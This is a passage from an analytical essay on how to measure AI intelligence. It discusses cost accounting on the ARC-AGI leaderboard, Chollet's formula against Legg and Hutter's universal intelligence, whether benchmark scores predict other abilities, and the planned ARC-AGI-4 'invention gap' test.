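Better methods lower costs too. Vakde's $2 model scored 27.5 per cent, and the two posts on Vakde's blog are dated only 11 weeks apart. This was a gain in efficiency, unlike OpenAI's price cut, but both look the same on a chart of dollars against scores. Counting processor-hours on named hardware would distinguish them better.

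Pretraining is harder to account for. As Vakde notes, the leaderboard includes the cost of running a language model on the test but not the cost of training it. A company could spend heavily on training a model with millions of similar puzzles, and the model would then look cheap because little computation was left for the test. But counting the full cost of training against one benchmark would also be unfair, since the model does other work too. Estimates for humans have the same problem, because ARC Prize's estimate of brain energy covers a 90-minute session and not the years of learning before it.

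Chollet's formula handles this better in principle. It counts whatever the trained model already knows about the solution as a prior, regardless of the resources used to acquire that knowledge. But nobody can compute the amount of prior knowledge, and outsiders often can't see the training data they might use to estimate it.

### All environments or only human ones

The formula does not fix the scope. Chollet chose tasks that matter to people, while Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter chose the widest scope they could define. They distilled about 70 existing definitions into the idea that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their measure, universal intelligence, is a weighted average of an agent's success over every environment that a computer could simulate. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves its weight, so an environment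 with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

Universal intelligence depends only on success, so it doesn't penalise computing or built-in knowledge. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical brute-force searcher that Hutter devised. AIXI weighs every program that fits its observations, as Solomonoff's method does, and chooses the action with the best expected result. Nobody can build it, because it would need unlimited computing.

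Chollet rejects a single absolute scale of intelligence. He argues that researchers can currently assess intelligence meaningfully only on human-relevant tasks, though he accepts that very different kinds of intelligence could exist. Limiting the scope to these tasks makes testing possible, since people can show that a task is solvable and how much experience it takes. However, the test can't measure an ability to learn things that no human can.

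The disagreement over scope comes partly from the choice of tasks and their values. Chollet's formula works with any tasks and task values, so one could apply it to all computable environments, using Legg and Hutter's weights. The two measures would still rank systems differently, because only Chollet's divides by priors and experience.

### Whether scores predict anything else

Chollet calls a test valid if performance on it predicts performance at other things. In 2019 he wrote that nobody had established this for ARC. He proposed large studies of people, followed by studies of how well successful AI solvers did at useful work.

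As with chess, a result that shows general ability in a person may not show it in a program. Even if studies found that people with high scores were better at every kind of mental work, a high-scoring model trained on millions of grid puzzles might not be.

The evidence from AI systems is mixed. According to The Decoder, ARC-AGI-1 was probably the first benchmark to pinpoint the breakthrough of reasoning models such as o3. That suggests the test responded to a real change in the technology, but a single breakthrough can't show how well a model's score predicts its performance elsewhere.

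In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* contrasted GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the newest models' success in mathematics and programming, including the refutation of an Erdős conjecture. The low score didn't mean that the model was weak at other difficult work, and it was partly due to the harness that OpenAI objected to.

By December, both the scores and AI's mathematical ability had improved. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team pointed to OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations and to Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. According to the team, these proofs and ARC-AGI-3 both require the ability to set goals, plan, remember and explore. The overlap is plausible, but AI improved at almost everything in 2026, so two rising trends are weak evidence of a connection. A better study would compare models released at about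 the same time to see whether those with higher ARC-AGI scores also did better at unrelated work.

A model's score on one of these benchmarks doesn't even reliably predict its score on another. Inkling 2 Small, for example, scored very differently on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Vakde argues that an earlier drop in scores, from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, shows that training hadn't given models a general ability to reason. If it had, Vakde says, the models that did well on the first test would have done well on the second. That doesn't follow, because a harder test lowers scores even when the ability it measures is general. But the drop does show that nobody could have predicted a model's ARC-AGI-2 score from its ARC-AGI-1 score.

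It is also unclear what the scores should predict. When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about Chollet's definition, Valiant replied that anyone proposing a model of intelligence has to say which important phenomenon it captures. ARC Prize partly answers this by defining artificial general intelligence as matching the learning efficiency of humans. Yet when Astra beat the human baseline for moves, the organisation declined to call it general intelligence, noting that the games have fixed rules and fixed goals, unlike the real world. That is a sensible limit on the claim, and it leaves open how far efficiency in such games extends to other kinds of learning.

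Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release the next version, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027. The foundation wants this version to measure something different, an "invention gap", using tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. The ARC Prize team thinks AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. An invention test could include the earlier step of finding a useful way to state the problem. Pfister and Jud complained that the grid puzzles come with this step already done.

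Marking such a test will be difficult. Its designers can't know the answer in advance, as they would for a grid puzzle, because the answer is an idea that nobody has had. They could instead check whether a proposed idea works. But if a solver could run the same check, it could generate ideas in bulk and submit whichever passed, so the designers would again have to decide how much search to allow.
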